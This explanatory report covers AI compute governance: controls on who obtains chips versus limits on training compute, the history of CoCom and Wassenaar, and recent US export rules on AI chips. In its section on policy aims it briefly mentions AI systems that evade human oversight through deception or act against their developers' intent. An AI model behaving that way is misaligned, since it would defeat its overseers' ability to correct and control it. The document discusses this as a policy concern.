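# Controlling who gets AI compute and controlling how much anyone may use

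## What separates controls on who gets compute from controls on how much anyone uses?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A model learns from data during training, and the developer then runs it for users, which is called inference. More training compute tends to produce more capable models, and *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) treats this relationship as the main reason for governments to take an interest in compute. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, is usually built with an enormous amount of compute.

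Governments can restrict compute in two ways. An actor-based control depends on the buyer's or user's country, headquarters, owners, or presence on a list. American limits on selling advanced chips to China are the best-known example. An activity-based control depends on what somebody does with compute, above all the size of a training run, regardless of who they are. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of very large models.

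Controls on who gets compute restrict particular buyers, while controls on how much anyone uses apply to everyone. They are easy to confuse because both concern the same chips and involve many technical numbers. A ban on chip exports to China still lets an American company train a model of any size. If the only rule were a limit on training runs, a Chinese company could buy whatever it liked as long as it stayed under the limit.

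### Why governments can control compute at all

Unlike a published algorithm, a chip can't be copied and emailed across a border. It sits in one place and does a finite amount of work per second, and whoever holds it can unplug it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the three properties usually cited as the basis for compute governance. Compute is detectable because big training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell or rent it, and quantifiable because operations can be counted.

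Outsiders can roughly estimate the world's stock of AI chips, which nobody could do for its stock of good ideas about algorithms. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses financial reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit). Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

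Controlling who gets compute is also easier because few companies supply AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the leading chips outside China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, they depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for both the most advanced silicon wafers and the packaging that joins processor to memory. Ownership is nearly as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter. A government that can give orders to a dozen firms can therefore regulate most of the supply. US export rules can also cover foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology.

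However, counting chips is easier than knowing what they do. An actor-based control on chips takes effect at a sale, which leaves an invoice and a shipment, whereas an activity-based control concerns events inside a data centre. As Ansari points out, power consumption alone does not show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation, and the American, European and British arrangements have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

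The owner of a chip is not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies and own very little of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A rule about selling chips therefore applies first to the cloud companies, while a rule about training applies to the AI developers who rent from them.

### From chips to training compute

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, which people write as a power of ten because it is so large. The figure 10^26, which appears in several rules and proposals, is a one followed by 26 zeros.

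FLOP is a quantity, whereas FLOP per second is a speed, and the two abbreviations look so alike that even specialists mix them up. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the quantity to the distance that a car has travelled. The speed of a chip tells you how fast the car can go. To get from one to the other you need to know how many chips are working, how hard, and for how long:

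training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds

A European Commission research centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes this as the hardware-based way of estimating training compute. The alternative uses the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so it requires information about the model that its developer may prefer to keep private.

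A developer with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but in real training runs chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% of that peak is a reasonable estimate. The cluster then performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, operations per second, and takes 25 million seconds to reach 10^26. With 100,000 chips and the same utilisation, training would take 29 days, though keeping that many chips busy together is harder.

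Export rules mostly use a different measure, total processing performance or TPP. It describes a chip and has nothing to do with any particular training run. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The Bureau, usually called BIS, is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of a step that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula multiplies this rate by 2 because the industry counts that step as two operations. TPP is therefore the chip's datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the length of the numbers in bits. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the length stops a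 manufacturer from making a chip look faster or slower by choosing a different number format. The main American threshold is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (300 × 16) or 600 trillion at 8 bits (600 × 8). The H100's TPP is about 16,000.

Suppose the developer in the example has only chips that run at the export threshold of 300 trillion operations per second. At the same 40% utilization, it would need about 33,000 of them to finish in 290 days. The run would be expensive and use a lot of electricity, and the extra wiring would probably lower utilization, but the model would still be trained with 10^26 FLOP. A limit on chip speed therefore raises the price of a large training run without setting a maximum on its size. A limit on training compute applies regardless of which chips are used.

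### Person, item, use and quantity

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* (the Export Administration Regulations) lists five facts that an exporter must establish to work out its duties under American law: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as supporting a weapons programme. The list does not include how much computation the buyer will go on to perform. If we add that, and count the destination and the recipient's other dealings as facts about the recipient, a rule on compute can specify four things: a person, an item, a use and a quantity.

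The licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) controls who gets compute. A seller needs a licence to export advanced computing items to any company, wherever it is located, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, but may not need one to supply an unrelated firm next door.

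The TPP threshold is a rule about the item. In its February 2025 form, the licence requirement depended almost entirely on the item, since a chip at or above 4,800 needed a licence for any destination. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has since gone back to requiring licences for listed groups of countries, and has added five more countries where it sees a risk of diversion.

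End-use controls require a licence when the exporter knows that an item will serve a named purpose. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present American controls, that purpose was use in a supercomputer located in or bound for China. An item that would otherwise have shipped without a licence could need one if it was going into such a machine.

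Article 51 of the European AI Act sets a threshold based on the quantity of compute used, whatever the developer's nationality. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which the 10,000 H100s in the example would reach in 29 days. Legal duties begin above this threshold, and Heim argues that such training-compute thresholds should only trigger a closer look at a model. A compute cap would go further, using the same arithmetic to bar everyone from exceeding a limit, or from exceeding it without a licence.

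Most real rules name several of these at once. The November 2026 rule that Morrison Foerster describes names all four. It requires a licence for advanced computing items (the item) in data centres that provide computing to customers remotely (the use), where the compute is "significant" (a vague quantity) and goes to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country (the person). So the presence of a number or the word "use" in a rule doesn't show which of the two designs it follows.

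A better test is to change one fact and keep the others the same. If the duty disappears when an American company replaces the Chinese one, with the same chips doing the same work, the control is actor-based. If it disappears when the company stays the same but its training run shrinks, the control is activity-based. The November rule's licence requirement for remote access depends on the customer's nationality and, to some degree, on the amount of compute. But it never applies to American customers, however much compute they use, so the rule is an actor-based control with a size condition.

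### Two aims and two tests of success

Governments restrict compute for two main reasons, and they need different evidence to know whether they have succeeded.

One aim of controlling who gets compute is strategic denial, which means keeping a rival state's capabilities below one's own by withholding what it needs. The stated reason for the 2022 rule is China's military modernisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security also quotes the statute behind American export controls, which states that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. Leadership is relative, so denial works if the rival stays behind, no matter how much both sides advance.

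People who study export controls on chips measure them with ratios. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip available in the United States with the fastest one that American rules let Nvidia export. Under the 2025 rules, the American chip had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the exportable one. The ratio fell to 3.54 after Washington approved exports of a better chip, the H200, in December 2025. Both figures assume that the controls hold and that nobody outside their reach sells a comparable chip, so they describe the gap that the rules permit and may overstate the real one. Because the measure is a ratio, it would rise if Nvidia released a faster chip in the United States, even if nothing changed in China.

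The other aim is to prevent catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse or through an AI system that acts against its developers' intent. The American executive order of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, introduced a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations and addressed dangers of this kind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes the order's list: models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human oversight through deception. Prevention succeeds only if no developer in any country does the dangerous thing, and it may fail if even one does.

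A policy can succeed at denial but fail at prevention, or the reverse. Suppose the leading state trains its best model with 10^27 FLOP and its rival manages 10^26. Some years later the figures are 10^28 and 10^27. The ratio is still ten to one, so denial has succeeded. But if 10^27 FLOP is enough to train a model that can design a pandemic virus, two states now have such a model where only one did before. Suppose instead that both states accept a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The rival catches up, so denial has failed, but prevention may have fully succeeded.

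The aim of preventing a catastrophe is "absolute" only in the sense that success isn't measured against a rival's position. No rule can reduce the chance of a catastrophe to zero, and one that halved it would be well worth having. Training compute is also only a proxy for danger, so the world could still be unsafe even if everyone respected a cap. The same type of control can also serve different aims. A government might deny chips to a country because it expects that country's developers to be the reckless ones, in which case it is using an actor-based control to prevent a catastrophe.

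Misuse by particular groups falls between the two aims. A government that wants to keep a terrorist organisation from designing a pathogen has a specific actor in mind, as in denial, and will naturally think first of keeping chips from that actor. But it wants to prevent the attack altogether, not just to keep the organisation worse at making pathogens than its own laboratories. And the organisation may never need to train a model itself if a developer not covered by export rules has already trained one that can design the pathogen and has released or leaked it.

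## How did export controls move from named enemies to neutral lists and back?

Governments restricted computer exports long before AI chips existed. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods, including computers, from the Soviet bloc and China. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, lists sensitive goods but names no target countries. In October 2022, the United States, acting alone, imposed chip controls openly aimed at China.

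### CoCom and its agreed targets

CoCom's members never signed a treaty and may never have written their agreement down, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. No member had a legal duty to obey CoCom's decisions. The governments kept its work secret, and publicity might have forced some of them to withdraw. By 1953 the United States, Canada, Japan and most of the European NATO allies had joined. They did agree that the controls were aimed at the Communist states.

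CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Members seldom argued about weapons or reactors, so most of their work concerned the industrial list, which was divided into grades. At the strictest grade, no member could sell an item to the Communist bloc without an exception. Members could sell some other items up to a set quantity. For items in the mildest grade, the seller's government only had to report the sale and monitor how the buyer used the item. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 in 1958 and later settled at around 150.

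A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to get its government to request an exception. Members' representatives considered these requests every week in Paris, and approval had to be unanimous, so any member could stop another member's sale. They approved nearly all of the requests. In 1977 they rejected 31 out of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. American firms also made a large share of the requests, about half in the early 1970s, probably because they led the world in computers, which made up well over half of the approved exceptions by value.

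CoCom's members agreed on which countries to target but did not treat them all alike. From 1952 to 1957 they applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union and its European allies, a gap known as the "China differential". When Western governments improved relations with China in the late 1970s, West German officials worried about a new differential in China's favour. They told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom might disintegrate if it did not treat all Communist countries equally.

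American aid held CoCom together in its first years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while all trade between Western and Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States could cut off aid to a country that shipped restricted goods to the Communist bloc. It never did, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or American officials had avoided a confrontation. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but CoCom lasted another four decades because its members still feared the Soviet military and would have controlled weapons exports even without CoCom.

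CoCom members agreed much less about civilian technology. The United States had the longest control list of its own and took the broadest view of what counted as military. It was also slow to answer other members' requests, and its allies suspected that it was protecting American companies. One computer sale became a standing example of these disputes. In July 1978 President Carter denied the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, and in April 1979 he reversed the decision. The contract went to a French firm. West German officials found the reversal bewildering, and even French officials criticised the original denial, although a French company had profited from it. The denial did not keep a computer from TASS, because a supplier in another CoCom country was ready to sell one.

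Competition between suppliers also led firms to break the rules. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), which compares CoCom with today's controls on China, recounts how Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold computer-controlled milling machines to Soviet buyers. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make propellers that left submarines too quiet for NATO to track. Toshiba had previously turned the Soviets down, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were already selling them similar equipment.

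CoCom's controls didn't stop the Soviet Union from being a dangerous military rival for four decades, but they may have slowed it down. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Both estimates came from a department with a stake in strict controls, and neither isolates the effect of the controls. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy was probably the bigger cause of the gap, because it could not spread and commercialise even the technology it did obtain.

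A smaller case from outside CoCom shows the effect more clearly. In 1962 the United States got NATO to embargo the large steel pipe that the Soviet Union needed for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany cancelled its contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the pipeline was finished about a year late, and that the embargo pushed the Soviet Union to build up its own pipe industry. A year's delay can matter in a war or an arms race, but it was a modest gain for an embargo that also angered several allies.

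### Wassenaar's list of goods

After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to control, and they disbanded it in 1994. The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement solved that problem by naming no target countries. They agreed that it would not be "directed against any state or group of states", and they invited former enemies to join. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) lists Russia, Ukraine, Poland and Hungary as members, alongside the United States and most of Western Europe.

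The 42 members maintain common lists of conventional weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each member decides for itself whether to license an export. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, members are expected to report their transfers of dual-use goods twice a year and notify the group of licence denials within 60 days.

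If the Netherlands refuses to sell a listed machine to a buyer in a country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, it tells the other members, so Japan learns that a Dutch official found the sale too risky. Japan may still sell the buyer the same machine the next day. Members call this an undercut, and nothing in the arrangement forbids it. The Netherlands could have vetoed the Japanese sale under CoCom, but it can't under Wassenaar. Lind and Mastanduno give the current example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. These machines are on the Wassenaar list, but no member has to withhold them from any particular destination.

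The notices still help cautious governments learn where suspicious buyers are, and an informal consensus has formed against sending arms or sensitive technology to certain states. But the arrangement depends on members having similar aims, which they have not had since Russia broke with the West. Members change the common lists by consensus, so each has a veto. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates to the lists, kept selling sensitive items to unstable destinations and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence.

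CoCom also required unanimity, but its rule favoured restriction because a single objection could block the sale of a listed item to the Soviet Union. In Wassenaar, a single objection keeps a new item off the list. Other members can still control that item under their own laws, but without a common standard, exporters in stricter countries can complain that their competitors face no such rule. The members also can't agree to target Russia through the arrangement while Russia has a vote. China is not a member, but they have never agreed to target it either.

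Wassenaar's neutral list covers exports to non-members and does not limit how many supercomputers a member may build and run at home. The members agree on which goods to watch and leave each government to choose the buyers, so the result is an actor-based control whose list of actors differs from one country to the next.

### Computer tiers and a limit that would not stay put

The United States set its own rules on who could buy fast computers. It had already agreed in 1984 with Japan, the other big manufacturer, to coordinate supercomputer sales to third countries. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, and the Biden administration revived this method for AI chips in January 2025.

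Tier 1 covered close allies such as Japan and Western Europe, and computers of any speed could go there without a licence. Tier 2 covered much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Central and Eastern Europe, where only very fast computers needed a licence. Tier 3 was for countries where the US government feared weapons programmes or diversion, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exports to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, were essentially banned.

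Officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 the tier 3 limits were 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. The figures below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. Those from 1996 onwards are the tier 3 limits for civilian buyers, which also applied to military buyers from August 2000.

| Date of the rule or announcement | Speed above which an export needed a licence (MTOPS) |
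|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. New desktop machines in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule an American seller would have needed a licence to send many of them to an office in Beijing. The 1996 limits drew on a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart at Stanford. According to a later summary by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the study found that controlling machines below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become less and less effective. Later increases followed the industry's plans. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor machine that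 manufacturers expected to sell widely by early 2001.

Congress tried to slow these increases. A defence act for the 1998 fiscal year required the President to justify each one by reporting whether foreign suppliers sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found the President's reports inadequate. For the August 2000 increase, the administration discussed 22 military applications, although a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

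GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) also called the whole system "ineffective", because the rule limited the speed of each machine and buyers could link many slow machines into a cluster. Clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the speed at which a single computer needed a licence. The report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told the auditors that people in China and India had the expertise to build such clusters.

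Two years later, GAO criticised the government for loosening the same controls. The White House had justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The prediction had come from the industry, which wanted the limit raised, and the Commerce Department had done no formal study of foreign supply. GAO added that the higher limit would let countries such as China buy computers they had found hard to build themselves.

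The State Department argued to the auditors that raising the limit would do little harm because clusters had already made the old one useless. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded instead that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. The Defense Department had a point, because clusters do well on problems that split into separate pieces but badly on those whose pieces must constantly exchange data. Los Alamos staff had also said that clusters were much harder to run than to put together. The controls therefore probably did keep some capability from some buyers, but nobody in the government had worked out which military programmes they were holding back, so officials could not tell whether a given increase was harmless.

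Enforcement also had gaps. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules, after Washington refused several exports for nuclear work. In 1997, Sun Microsystems' Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Chinese military research institute a computer without a licence, and the machine went back to the United States that November. China allowed no American checks on delivered computers until 1998, and in January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 inspections were overdue.

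The unit of measurement became outdated along with the limits. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and took little account of how fast data moved between processors and memory. It also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in bulk for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure that the Wassenaar members had adopted the previous December. The new formula multiplies a computer's peak rate on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second, by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and the Bureau considered them the most useful for national security work.

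The members set the new limit at 0.75 of these weighted units. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). They chose that level partly because China had already built clusters fast enough to rank among the world's 500 fastest computers. GAO found that the President's report on this change again did not fully meet the legal requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit once more in 2011, after a Wassenaar decision in December 2009.

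The 2006 formula ignored operations on short numbers because they were a poor indicator of how well a computer could run nuclear or aerospace simulations. AI developers now do most of their training with short numbers, and today's chip rules use a measure, total processing performance, that counts these operations. Officials who choose a measure of speed have to predict what the dangerous work will look like, and those of 2006 could hardly have foreseen AI training with short numbers.

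### Naming a target again

The United States restricted particular Chinese companies before it restricted the country. The first Trump administration cut the telecoms firm ZTE off from American products for violating sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and then limited Huawei's access to chips. The October 2022 rule extended controls to China's advanced computing and semiconductor industries as a whole.

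Washington issued its own rules rather than take the matter to Wassenaar, where Russia had a vote. It also negotiated separately with a few governments whose companies matter to the chip supply chain, including Japan and the Netherlands. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes these arrangements as attempts to coordinate with small groups of like-minded states. They are quicker to make than a worldwide agreement, and Washington could begin before its partners had agreed because American law applies to many foreign products made with American technology.

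Lind and Mastanduno expect this effort to face the same problems as CoCom, under worse conditions. The Soviet Union threatened Western Europe directly and traded little with it, whereas China is central to the world economy and a more distant military threat to most American allies. European and East Asian countries also have more trade to lose than the United States. Chinese firms absorb Western technology and improve on it, while Soviet factories struggled to use it.

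The comparison is limited because CoCom had to police machine tools, chemicals, metals and much else, with many possible suppliers for each. The supply of advanced chips is far more concentrated, and Lind and Mastanduno themselves treat semiconductors as close to the ideal case for this kind of pressure. But the few countries where the suppliers are based would bear nearly all the lost sales, and if any one of them defected, it would do more damage than the sale of a French milling machine did under CoCom.

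Some writers want a formal body to replace the separate deals. Lind and Mastanduno cite a 2024 proposal by Andrei Brunel for a treaty on semiconductor exports, amid calls to make Wassenaar a treaty that explicitly targets China and Russia. Russia, as a member, would presumably block that change, so supporters would need to found a new organisation without it.

The case for a treaty is that CoCom had no penalty for members that ignored its decisions. But the officials who ran CoCom mostly wanted to keep it informal. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 that a formal CoCom would probably collapse, since governments would have to defend the embargo in their parliaments and France would not acknowledge it publicly. A government in Europe or East Asia that sells heavily to China would face the same difficulty today, and might accept an informal agreement though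 it could never sign a formal one.

A successor to CoCom would also need a rule for exceptions, which the United States might be reluctant to accept. In April 2025 President Trump restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. By August he had allowed them again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. If the successor had existed then, with CoCom's rule and the H20 on its list, he would have needed every other member's consent before allowing the sales.

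## How do controls on who may obtain AI chips work?

American chip controls work through licences, which is why President Trump could reverse his H20 restrictions within months. A seller applies to BIS, which grants or refuses each application. Officials can tighten or loosen the controls by changing which sales need a licence or how they judge applications. News reports often confuse the two, but when a sale needs a licence, approval may be almost certain or almost impossible depending on how officials judge the application.

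### One sale, step by step

Suppose a Taiwanese company builds servers with Nvidia H100s and wants to sell them to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, so the seller must first find out whether American law applies to them.

American export law reaches chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The item must also be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. Nvidia designs the H100 in California and TSMC makes it with American machines, so the chip meets the condition on how it was made. An equally fast chip designed by a Chinese company would usually meet it too if TSMC made it, because TSMC also uses American machines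 for its other customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the condition on destinations to more countries in 2023, and Morrison Foerster reports that it now covers the whole world.

According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS added two more direct product rules in December 2024, covering foreign-made chipmaking equipment and goods bound for certain blacklisted companies. It also put high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, on the control list. A foreign firm that ignores a direct product rule risks being blacklisted itself and losing access to American goods.

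A product can be subject to American law without needing a licence, so the seller next checks whether the chip is on the control list. The H100 is on it because its TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The list also has matching entries for computers and other equipment that contain such chips, so a server containing an H100 is covered too.

Then the seller looks up the destination. American regulations sort countries into groups, and the seller needs a licence to send a listed chip to China, Russia, much of the Middle East and various other places. The United States added Malaysia in November 2026.

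The seller must also identify the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain. If that parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, the sale needs a licence wherever the chips are going.

Every party to the sale has to be checked against the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of foreign companies, institutes and people that the government considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. A company on the list often needs a licence for anything subject to American export law, including goods that anybody else could buy freely. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on it. According to BIS, they add a name by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove or change one. BIS added 140 entries at once in December 2024 (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls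 Through New Interim Rules*, 2024).

A buyer that passes all these checks may still need a licence because of what it will do with the chips, such as renting them to Chinese companies.

If the sale needs a licence, the chance of getting one depends on the licensing policy. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good case. Under a presumption of approval, it agrees unless it finds a problem. Under case-by-case review, it presumes neither. In 2023, BIS adopted a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau. It adopted a presumption of approval for the other countries on its list, unless the buyer or its parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A seller therefore needed a licence to ship H100s to either Riyadh or Beijing, but could in principle expect approval only for Riyadh.

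### From destination to headquarters and back

Under the October 2022 controls, whether a listed chip needed a licence depended on where it was being sent. Shipping one to China required a licence, but a Chinese company that wasn't on the Entity List could have the same chip delivered to its subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence.

BIS closed that gap on 17 November 2023 with the headquarters test. It also added countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to the list of destinations because it feared that chips might reach China through them.

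Some sellers then thought for a year that the headquarters test no longer applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, but nobody said clearly whether the headquarters test still applied. In guidance published on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that it did, and that sellers had needed licences for Chinese-owned firms abroad all along. In June, the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

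The confusion may have had a large effect. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026), a Quartz article that draws on Reuters reporting, cites an unnamed source in the chip supply chain who estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips went through the gap. That is one person's estimate, and it doesn't show how many of those chips would have reached the same companies some other way. The guidance did not make data centres stop using the chips they already had.

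BIS presented the guidance as a clarification, but sellers now face a harsher legal standard than in 2023. The headquarters test originally applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were going to a Chinese-owned company. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that the provision now containing the test imposes strict liability. A seller can break the law even if the buyer deceived it, so sellers have a strong reason to investigate their customers and perhaps to turn away honest ones whose ownership is hard to trace.

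In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to controls based on the destination country. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sale.

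The table shows who needed a licence to receive an H100 after each change. It leaves out the Entity List, the rules on end use, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

| In force from | Any buyer in China | Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | American-owned company in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Yes | No | No | No |
| November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
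| November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the seller reports the sale |

Since November 2026, a company selling AI chips to Malaysia has had to apply for a license unless the buyer is American. Previously, it had to worry about the controls only if the buyer was Chinese.

This treatment puts pressure on governments as well as buyers. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system. Singapore's government replied that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). The government was also consulting American officials about the details.

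### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The headquarters test concerns the country at the top of the ownership chain. It does not cover unlisted companies that belong to firms on the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS issued the 50% rule, or Affiliates Rule, to close this gap. Under the rule, a company at least half owned by listed firms would face the same restrictions as its owners.

The rule applied for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and the agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. So the Entity List does not currently cover a subsidiary just because its parent is listed.

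The reason for the suspension is diplomatic. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) ties the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China made a matching move, suspending its own ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 American entities for another two months as part of an agreement reached in trade talks.

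The suspension probably matters less for advanced AI chips than it seems to. The seller still needs a licence under the headquarters test, because a listed Chinese company's subsidiary has a Chinese parent. The suspension has more effect on goods that the headquarters test does not cover, such as less advanced components and many kinds of equipment.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny a licence to export any chip of the H100's class to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the processor and its memory, under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The listing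 threshold did not change, so every sale of such a chip to China still needs a licence.

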